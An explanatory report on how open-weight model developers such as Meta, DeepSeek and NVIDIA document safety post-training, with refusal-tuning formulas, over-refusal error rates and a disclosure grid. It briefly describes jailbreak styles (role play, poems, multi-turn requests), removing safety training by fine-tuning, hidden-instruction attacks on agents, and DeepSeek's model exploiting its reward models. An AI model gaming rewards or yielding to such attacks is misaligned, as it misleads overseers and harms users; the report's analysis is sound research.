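# What open-weight model reports disclose about their safety post-training

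## What open-weight developers publish and how to compare it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the next, and they largely determine how the model responds to an input. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and NVIDIA have all released open-weight language models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hosting site can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

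Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Most developers keep the training code and data private, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Outsiders who want to know why a model behaves as it does therefore rely largely on the developer's own account, usually a long technical report. Many of these reports describe in detail how the developer taught the model to reason, write code and use tools, but give much less space to how the developer taught it to handle harmful requests. Comparing the two fairly requires some knowledge of what a developer could disclose about each.

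### From text predictor to assistant

The chip maker NVIDIA also builds open-weight models, and its report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is a useful example because it gives a fairly full account of how one was trained. In pre-training, NVIDIA had the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 25 trillion tokens of text, the first 20 trillion chosen for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. Some developers already address safety at this stage by filtering dangerous material out of the text. Pre-training produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but mainly continues whatever text it receives.

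Everything after that is post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example conversations. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target. NVIDIA did this in two passes. The first averaged the error over all tokens, so longer answers had more influence. The second gave every conversation equal weight regardless of length.

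Many of the target answers came from other developers' models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It transfers skills efficiently, and it can also transfer style, including how a model phrases its refusals.

Reinforcement learning came next. In this stage, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. NVIDIA began with tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, then moved to long software engineering tasks, and finished with tasks scored by a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers where no simple check exists. For a larger model in the same family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist teacher models and distilled them into one student model, with the teachers guiding the student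 token by token on text it had written.

Safety training can enter this sequence as example conversations in supervised fine-tuning, as a scored task in reinforcement learning (NVIDIA lists safety among the Ultra environments), through the reward model's preferences, or by inheritance from a teacher model. The Super report describes a separate safety portion of the fine-tuning data. NVIDIA took prompts from four named collections and added synthetic ones on over-refusal, demographic bias, copyright and newer attack techniques. Classifiers helped assign each prompt a response mode: offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part and ignore the rest. NVIDIA then generated a short reasoning trace about each prompt's risks and an answer to match, and removed answers that a moderation classifier flagged.

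### One refusal, from rule to error rate

Refusal tuning is the part of safety training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), by OpenAI researchers, lays out every step of its method, which few later documents do. The procedure is easiest to follow with two prompts from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026): "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

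Developers start by writing a content policy, which defines which requests count as unsafe, and a behaviour policy, which sets the right kind of response to each. Mu and colleagues used three kinds of response: a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help; a soft refusal, which is gentler and more specific, for instance when someone mentions self-harm; and compliance. Under rules like these, the first question about shooting calls for a hard refusal and the second for a helpful answer about photography.

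For each prompt that deserves a hard refusal, the researchers then had a model generate four replies: one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (for example, one that scolds the user or one that wanders off the subject) and one reply containing the forbidden material. Under the policy, they rank in that order. For the photography question, a full answer ranks highest and a refusal lowest. The researchers also used the ideal replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

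The ranking then has to become a number that reinforcement learning can use. A grader model reads each reply and estimates the probability that simple statements about it are true: it apologises, it refuses, it is judgmental, it complies. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for these estimates. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained without unsafe requests. Left to itself, that reward model did not separate good refusals from forbidden content at all. The researchers therefore chose the numbers w to minimise, over pairs of ranked replies,

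loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply).

If the ideal refusal scores 2 and the shooting instructions score 3, the loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. It reaches zero only when the refusal scores at least one point higher than the instructions. Once the reward weights are fixed, the model generates replies to prompts, and training shifts it towards replies with higher rewards. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 safety-relevant conversations, including harmless ones, and hand-labelled 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions.

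Afterwards, the model may still answer a harmful request, or it may refuse a harmless one because it resembles something harmful (over-refusal). Mu and colleagues measured both errors for three versions of a large model. The table converts their success rates into error rates. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, from which they drew 790 prompts that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. XSTest is a set of prompts, many of them harmless but alarmingly worded, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

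| Training | Forbidden content, human evaluation | Harmless requests refused, human evaluation | Forbidden content, unsafe WildChat prompts | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The model trained with human labels was the safest but also the most over-cautious. The model trained with rules was slightly less safe but recovered most of the lost helpfulness. The scores also depend heavily on the test. The helpfulness-only model's safety score is tolerable in the human evaluation but poor on WildChat, probably in large part because the human evaluation consisted mostly of harmless prompts and the safety score covers all answers.

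Neither error rate means much without the other. After their first run with human labels, Mu and colleagues had a model with a perfect safety score that also refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. They traced the fault to the comparison data, which had too few examples of refusals ranked low on harmless prompts, and had to fix the data before continuing. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer also shifted the balance between the two errors. The wording of the target answers matters too. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases push a model to rely on surface cues, and that training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals at a similar level of safety. A developer that discloses only that it "trained the model to refuse harmful requests" therefore omits most of what determines these error rates.

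Refusal scores can also mislead, because a model that does not refuse a request has not necessarily helped with it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a classifier to judge refusal and harm separately for Olmo-3-7B-Base, a base model with no post-training. The model refused 56.3% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and gave a harmful response to 27.3%, so at least 16% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

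Fixed prompt sets like these measure average behaviour. In red-teaming, people or programs look for exceptions by trying to make the model misbehave. They might present a forbidden request as role-play or spread it over several turns. With open weights, an attacker can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

### Four kinds of document

Developers spread information about safety post-training across technical reports and model cards. A technical report is a long paper on how a model was built and how it performs, and it normally describes the training methods. A model card is a shorter, formatted text file published with the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 to cover a model's intended use, test results and limits. Technical reports tend to be more informative, even though only model cards have content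 standards. In *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of how 26 code-writing models disclose the ethics of their sourcing, technical papers averaged 2.47 points per topic and model cards averaged 1.77.

A system card covers a product as people use it, and a deployed product contains more than a model. ChatGPT, an example from Bengio and colleagues, combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. Test results for such a system may depend considerably on parts that don't come with downloaded weights.

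The last kind of document concerns a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A guard model's report can cover harm categories and labelled data thoroughly without explaining how the main model learned to refuse. Anyone running open weights can also leave the guard out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external filters valuable to release but trivial to disable.

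A document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. OpenAI's main document on its gpt-oss models is called a "model card" but contains much of what a technical report would.

### What the weights leave out

A researcher with a model's weights can learn a lot by sending it thousands of prompts, counting its refusals and studying its internal activity. The developer's documentation still matters because many different rules could produce the same refusals. If a model declines a question about lock-picking, the developer may have written a rule about burglary, the model may have overgeneralised from examples about weapons, or it may have learned to refuse from a teacher model. Chae and colleagues call this last possibility a "hidden heritage" problem, in which downstream users cannot tell whether a refusal style came from upstream.

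Some of the training data can be recovered from the weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered significant amounts of post-training data from open models, including safety data, and found that simple text matching would have undercounted it at least tenfold. The recovered data does not show how many examples the developer used, who wrote or labelled them, or what the developer discarded. Tests leave no trace in the weights unless the developer trained on the results, so the downloaded file would not otherwise show whether a red team spent an afternoon or six months on the model.

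### The comparison grid

Seven questions cover the steps above, and each applies to capability training as naturally as to safety training.

| Question | For capability | For safety |
|---|---|---|
| What behaviour did the developer aim at? | The skills and what counts as success | Which requests to refuse, answer or handle with care |
| Which prompts did it use, and how many? | Problems, code repositories, tool tasks | Harmful prompts, harmless look-alikes, attacks |
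| Who or what wrote and labelled the answers? | Teacher models, experts, automatic checkers | Teacher models, annotators, safety classifiers |
| Which training method did it use, and at what stage? | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation | The same |
| What was the reward? | Passing tests, correct answers, preference scores | Refusal rules, preference scores, penalties |
| Who tested the model adversarially, and how? | Searches for shortcuts and brittle skills | Red-teaming, jailbreaks, tampering |
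| What were the results, with and without the training? | Scores before and after | Both error rates before and after |

The last question requires a comparison because some refusals do not come from safety training. The Olmo base model refused more than half of the unsafe prompts before any post-training, and Mu and colleagues saw safety improve during reinforcement learning on purely helpful data. Readers therefore cannot tell from a good final score alone what the safety training contributed.

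Each answer gets one of four grades, the lowest being "not mentioned". "Stated" means the developer names a step without describing it, as in "we used reinforcement learning for safety". "Described" means a reader can follow what the developer did, but important details are missing. "Enough to repeat" means another team with the necessary computing power could carry out the step from the published text, data and code. An answer counts wherever the developer published it, but information about a guard model's training does not count as an answer about the main model.

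Two neighbouring passages in NVIDIA's Super report show how the grading works. For command-line skills, NVIDIA gives the number of training examples (84,864), splits them by source and names DeepSeek-V3.2 as the main model that produced the solutions. For safety, it names the prompt collections and explains the response modes, but gives no count and does not identify the model that wrote the answers. Both passages get "described" for the behaviour they target. For who wrote the answers, the command-line passage gets "described" and the safety passage gets only "stated", a real but modest gap, because it discloses only that the answers are synthetic.

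The grid measures only what developers wrote, not what they did or how well they did it. Casper and colleagues, who sorted developers' reports into four levels by how much information each contained about a given safeguard, warn that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". The same is true here, and a developer can also describe a poor method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

A long safety section can also disclose little. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't say what had been tested. A page of such disclaimers would still get "not mentioned" on most rows. By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on another model in the family, describes its safety fine-tuning data in two sentences that give the purpose, the number of examples (about 4,000) and the four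 prompt collections.

Having only 4,000 safety examples alongside 822,000 examples of conversational tool use probably isn't good evidence that the developer neglected safety. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, human safety data made up about 3% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the reward model's data, which was enough to produce the most cautious of the three models. In the grid, a developer therefore gets credit for disclosing the number, whatever its size.

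Grades can also go out of date. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely update their documentation when they change a model's training or safeguards, so a grade applies only to one version at one time. Choosing between "stated" and "described" takes judgement, and careful readers will sometimes disagree. Any disclosure graded below "enough to repeat" rests on the word of the developer, which has an obvious interest in looking careful.

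## Meta's Llama: from a long safety chapter to no technical report

Meta was once unusually open about safety training. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), has a long chapter on how Meta trained the chat models to handle harmful requests. Meta published another long paper with Llama 3 in 2024. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card but no technical report.

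### The Llama 2 chapter

Meta started by giving its annotators written instructions. The annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers, each combining a risk category with a style of attack. The categories were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or money. The attacks included false premises, misspellings, role play and languages other than English. Annotators also wrote the answer the model should have given. The guidelines called for answers that first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks, and then added further information if possible.

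After a few thousand of these examples, Meta stopped collecting them, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. Annotators instead compared pairs of answers and chose the safer one. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Meta excluded all cases where an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total, including those for helpfulness.

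Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might struggle with two goals that sometimes conflict. Each learned by minimising

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer − m)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that grows with how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The loss is therefore small only if the preferred answer wins by clearly more than the margin. On Meta's own safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time, and 94.3% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better. The helpfulness model managed 62.8% and 89.9% on the same data, so the separate safety model brought only a modest gain in accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever Meta had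 tagged a prompt as risky or the safety score fell below 0.15.

Meta also used context distillation. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, recorded the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This sometimes turned good answers into vague ones, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

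In the most informative experiment, Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score improved markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the experiment mainly shows that the model moved towards Meta's guidelines.

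False refusals also rose with more safety data. With all the safety data included, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary harmless prompts. But the rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. Their expertise ranged from cybersecurity and election fraud to civil rights and creative writing. They found, for example, that asking for a song or poem reliably got early models to produce content they otherwise withheld. Meta used the results in further training and measured progress by how many successful attacks each person wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. All of this work targeted answers in English, although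 some prompts were in other languages.

Meta's final human evaluation used about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and three raters judged each answer. Meta reported violation rates by model size, risk category and conversation length. Llama 2 did worst on unqualified advice, partly because raters penalised answers that lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Some of the recorded violations were therefore fairly mild.

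### Llama 3 kept the chapter and changed the method

For Llama 3, Meta explicitly aimed to balance preventing unsafe answers against avoiding over-refusal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measures unsafe answers by the violation rate and over-refusal by the false refusal rate. The training data paired adversarial prompts with similar-looking borderline prompts that the model should answer. Meta also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and checked new safety data against it.

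Larger and smaller models needed different mixtures of safety data because they differed in how well they learned from it. Meta plotted the two error rates for different mixtures, and the plots show that developers can't copy a ratio from one model size to another. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta also compared the error rates with and without its guard model, Llama Guard. The figures without Llama Guard are the relevant ones for anyone who downloads only the main model.

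The training algorithm also changed. Llama 2 had used proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, in its last rounds. Llama 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without scoring new answers during training. Meta disclosed that it included safety examples in this stage too.

### What Llama 4's card left out

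The Llama 4 card gives the amount and broad sources of the pre-training data. Scout, the smaller model, was pre-trained on 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page that reproduces text from the card. The sources include public posts on Instagram and Facebook, and disclosing the sources earned Meta a point in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

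On safety, Meta said that the data included borderline and adversarial prompts and that the answers followed tone guidelines. ConductAtlas' *Red Teaming and Critical Risk Evaluation* records that Meta also reported recurring red-teaming exercises. Meta told developers to deploy Llama Guard and other external protections. The card has no results from tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

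Readers have to turn to other release materials for the overall order of post-training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical reference that draws on those materials, lists light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. That sequence doesn't show where safety training took place.

The comparison grid gives these grades for safety:

| Question | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) |
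|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Described: risk categories, parts of a good answer | Described: two error rates, refusal tone | Stated |
| Prompts and their number | Described: topics, attack styles, approximate totals | Described: adversarial and borderline prompts | Stated |
| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Described: annotators working to guidelines | Described: annotators and synthetic data | Stated |
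| Method and stage | Described | Described | Stated |
| Reward | Described: separate safety reward model | Described: preference pairs | Not mentioned |
| Adversarial testing | Described: over 350 people, success rates | Described: specialist teams | Stated |
| Results with and without the training | Described: six amounts of safety data | Described: different data mixtures | Not mentioned |

Neither early paper discloses "enough to repeat" Meta's safety post-training, because Meta kept the safety data private. An outside team could still have built something similar from either paper, but not from the Llama 4 card.

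With Llama 4, Meta disclosed less about capability training as well as safety, so the release is not a clear case of selective disclosure. The two earlier papers are also rated mostly "described" on capability training, and Llama 4 rates lower there too because no report explained how Meta built its coding or reasoning data. The loss on safety is easier to see because the earlier safety chapters were so detailed.

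### A risk assessment without malicious retraining

Later in 2025, Meta released the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. This time it published a technical paper, *CWM* (2025), and a separate assessment of severe risks. The current version of that assessment, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated May 2026, but the 2025 paper already summarised the assessment's findings.

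Meta justified releasing CWM by comparing it with three existing open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. It tested all four for hacking skill and for chemical and biological knowledge, reasoning that CWM's release should add little danger if it was no more capable than the others. On 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Maverick solved 7. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta rated CWM's risk as "moderate" and released it.

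Meta assumed in its tests that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development", so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains the model to remove its safety training or add harmful skills. Meta called such testing valuable, said it intended to try it in future, and cited OpenAI's earlier tests of a retrained gpt-oss.

This assumption doesn't suit open weights. Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't need to know how to retrain it, because one expert can do so and post the result for everyone else. The relevant attacker is therefore the most skilled person willing to share a retrained model, but Meta tested for a much less skilled one.

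Meta's conclusion may be right despite the mistake. Meta reports few refusals on the chemical and biological questions, so removing CWM's refusals would matter little there. On the hacking tasks, Meta noticed some vague, general answers that safety training might have caused. The comparison models can also be retrained, so CWM might remain no more dangerous than they are, but Meta did not test whether retraining helps CWM more than it helps them.

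### Open weights again in 2026

Meta renewed its public commitment to open weights in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. That month Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running software agents on home computers.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* model card describes safety training in a few lines. Meta trained the model on selected examples of correct behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to penalise policy violations and reward help with legitimate requests. It also used synthetic data on handling private information. The card does not give the amount of data used. According to the card, Meta tested refusal of harmful requests and responses to borderline prompts, but the card reports neither a violation rate nor a false refusal rate. The safety scores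 in its main results table cover privacy and attacks on agents. In one test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

Meta tested Glimmer's chemical and biological knowledge directly, but inferred its risk ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark 1.0, which is generally stronger and had received the same ratings.

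A technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), followed in October. It covers architecture, pre-training and post-training, and has a section on making local agents trustworthy through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before the report appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already rated Glimmer more open than Llama 4 Maverick, partly because Meta had disclosed more of its methods.

The larger release, Muse Spark Open, came on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and is the model Meta had promised in August, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise considerations of their own. The announcement does not explain what the extra training involved. It directs readers to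 the model card for results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

Meta still writes at length about safety, but the subject has changed. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the original, closed Muse Spark, presents evaluations of catastrophic risks and then of content safety and general behaviour. When Meta announced this type of report, it promised risk assessments, test results, reasons for release decisions and remaining limitations, but not safety training data. Such a report may be more useful than the Llama 2 chapter for deciding whether to use a model, but is probably less useful for learning how to train a safe one.

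### Whether new training methods explain the gap

By 2023 Meta had shown that a company could describe its safety training in detail without releasing the underlying data. It therefore had its own example to follow when it gave a thin account of Llama 4. It could also still write technical reports, since it published one on CWM in the same year as Llama 4.

A more serious explanation for the shorter disclosures is that the training changed. Annotators wrote much of Llama 2's safety data by hand, whereas Muse Glimmer learned largely from a bigger model. If a model learns its refusals from another model, readers learn little about the source of those refusals from the number of annotators. Llama 4 may also have had less safety training than its predecessors, which would partly explain a short description, but the published material doesn't show whether it did.

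New methods change what a developer needs to explain without making it harder to explain. Meta replaced its main algorithm between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and still wrote a detailed safety section. It has also documented distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that Meta recorded the teacher's 256 highest-scoring options for each token during pre-training. Meta later collected the teacher's attempts at reasoning and tool tasks, kept only those above a reward threshold, and removed any that revealed the teacher's identity. Meta could describe any refusals the model inherited from its teacher in the same way, by naming the teacher, the prompts and the filter.

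## DeepSeek: R1, V4 and the separate safety documents

The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It released the weights with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in September published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* with far more on safety. V4 followed in April 2026 with a long technical report and a separate model card. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on the conditions under which it will release weights. These documents disclose a fair amount about R1's safety training but almost nothing about V4's.

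### The R1 preprint

The preprint explains the reasoning training in stages. DeepSeek took its existing base model, V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand long worked solutions. It then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

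advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. A last stage of reinforcement learning covered requests of all kinds and included safety training. DeepSeek wrote that it judged helpfulness on the final answer only, but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. This matters because a model could give dangerous information in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. The preprint does not give the number of safety prompts, the rules for what to refuse,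 or any results on harmful requests.

The R1 preprint contains one figure on over-refusal, in a discussion of factual accuracy. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while the older V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and wrote that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%. The preprint therefore discloses a fairly large drawback of the safety training but doesn't measure the benefit.

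R1 may also have learned some of its refusals from V3's training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that R1 reused non-reasoning data from V3's supervised fine-tuning, which could have included refusals.

### What the *Nature* version added

DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that it had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta had done for Llama 2. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines. The safety model therefore learned to rate answers individually, whereas Meta trained its safety model on comparisons between two answers.

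This choice probably affects how a model refuses. A safe-or-unsafe label can't distinguish a considerate refusal from a curt one, or a needless refusal from a helpful answer, since all of them are safe. During reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and responses to it earned only the matching reward. If the safety set contained harmless prompts that looked dangerous, refusing them would have lost the model little reward. This may partly explain the refusals on Chinese SimpleQA, although DeepSeek did not test that explanation.

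The later version also reports that the reinforcement learning data included 12,000 harmlessness questions. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. With more steps using those rewards, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward models, scoring well without answering better. DeepSeek did not publish the safety guidelines.

A safety report in the paper's supplement describes the "risk control system" around DeepSeek's hosted service. The system checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of review instructions, which DeepSeek published. The system withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as too risky. The risk control system doesn't come with the weights, so DeepSeek advised anyone building a service on R1 to add something comparable.

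DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks, including XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 types of harm, and ran further tests in 50 languages and with jailbreaks. It reported results with and without the risk control system. It rated the safety of R1 alone, which is what people get when they download it, as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 with the risk control system as considerably safer. Jailbreaks sharply raised the share of unsafe answers.

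DeepSeek could have included some of this in the January preprint, since it must have built the safety reward model before it finished R1. Its benchmark tests compared R1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so at least some of the published testing took place after R1's weights were public and could not have informed the release.

Peer review seems to have prompted much of the new material. According to *Nature*'s editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), the reviewers raised concerns about the lack of information on safety tests, and DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had evaluated R1 and how the model compared with its rivals.

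### How DeepSeek trained V4

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes post-training in two steps. DeepSeek first trains many specialist models, then merges them into one.

DeepSeek trains each specialist by fine-tuning the base model on examples from one field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and then applying GRPO with prompts and rewards chosen for that field. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying how heavily it penalises long answers and how much text the model can handle at once.

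For tasks with no simple check for a right answer, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative one, which reasons in words about how well an answer meets a written rubric. The same model writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. If V4 learned refusals this way, the rubrics would amount to its behaviour policy, but DeepSeek has not published them or said whether any concern safety.

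The merging step is called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and training pulls its probability for each next token towards the probabilities that the specialists, now acting as teachers, would have given. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and minimised

loss = w₁ D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ D(student, teacher 2) + …

where each w is the weight of a teacher, and D, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student is from that teacher. At a single position in the text, D is the sum over all possible tokens of

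student's probability × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability).

Suppose the student responds to a harmful request by starting with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with a probability of 0.5. A cautious teacher would give 0.9 and 0.1. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. If a second teacher, trained only on coding, gives 0.1 and 0.9 and has equal weight, the two teachers' effects cancel out and the student still refuses half the time.

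DeepSeek writes that the student learns selectively from whichever expert suits the task, so a real merger should be less crude than this example. But the example shows that it matters for safety whether any teacher specialised in handling harmful requests, and how much weight that teacher had. The report gives neither the full list of teachers nor their weights. NVIDIA used a similar method for Nemotron 3 Ultra and at least listed safety among its training environments.

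DeepSeek describes the engineering in much more detail. Earlier work often estimated D from only the token the student had written, which saves memory but makes training unstable. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000. Storing these probabilities for every teacher would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek saved each teacher's last internal state and recomputed the probabilities when it needed them. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so it loaded each teacher's final layer only once per batch.

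### Win rates for 36 kinds of everyday writing

DeepSeek measured V4's skills in similar detail. To test practical writing in Chinese, it compared V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3,170 prompts and divided the results into 36 categories. V4-Pro won 62.7% of the comparisons overall. Its win rate was 73.3% for emails and letters, 50.9% for advertising copy and 54.0% for professional texts. Some categories are very small, and the one for spoken congratulations contains a single prompt, which V4-Pro won.

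A second table covers 2,837 creative writing prompts in 18 genres, with separate scores for following instructions and for quality. V4 did well on fan fiction but followed instructions better than Gemini on only 8 of 30 requests for song lyrics. DeepSeek also tested 196 harder prompts, with complex constraints or several turns of conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4 on these by 52.0% to 45.9%.

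DeepSeek's tests of office and coding work are just as specific. Human judges compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks from 13 industries. For coding, DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after a quality check. V4-Pro passed 67% of them, compared with 70% for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also asked 85 employees whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. Respondents reported careless mistakes, misread prompts and overthinking.

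These results make V4 look strong, but they also include losses and weaknesses. DeepSeek discloses much less about the training data. It doesn't give the number of fine-tuning examples or reinforcement learning prompts for any specialist, and it refers to its earlier papers for many settings. Another team could learn the method from the report but could not reproduce the model.

### What the V4 report contains on safety

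*DeepSeek-V4* has no passage on safety training, refusals, harmful requests or red-teaming. It reports no violation rate, false refusal rate or safety benchmark score.

A search for related words finds only passages about other subjects. DeepSeek suggests using one of the reasoning modes for "medium-risk decisions". For maximum reasoning effort, it adds an instruction to test the model's logic against "adversarial scenarios", which concerns careful thinking. The closest thing to a safeguard is the sandbox system in which V4 was trained on agent tasks. One type of sandbox runs each task in a small virtual machine for stronger isolation. This protects DeepSeek's computers from the model's code during training but doesn't affect the finished model's answers to users. For pre-training, DeepSeek describes removing machine-generated and templated web pages, since such pages could have lowered the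 model's quality, but mentions no filter for dangerous material.

The V4 report could easily have included a few paragraphs on refusals, since it also covers congratulatory messages, slide design and employees' opinions. Readers might not expect a full safety chapter, because the report calls V4 a "preview version" and its title emphasizes efficiency with very long texts. R1's history suggests that DeepSeek may have done the safety work and may describe it later.

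### A model card that downloaders may never see

DeepSeek keeps a second set of documents on the transparency pages of its website. These include the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026), issued within days of the release, which covers the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses and training data. The card does not include safety results or describe refusal training either.

According to the card, DeepSeek's research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for post-training, by hand or automatically, and a small portion may draw on what users typed into the service. DeepSeek promises to encrypt and anonymise this user input. The card covers post-training data as a whole and does not identify who wrote or labelled the safety examples.

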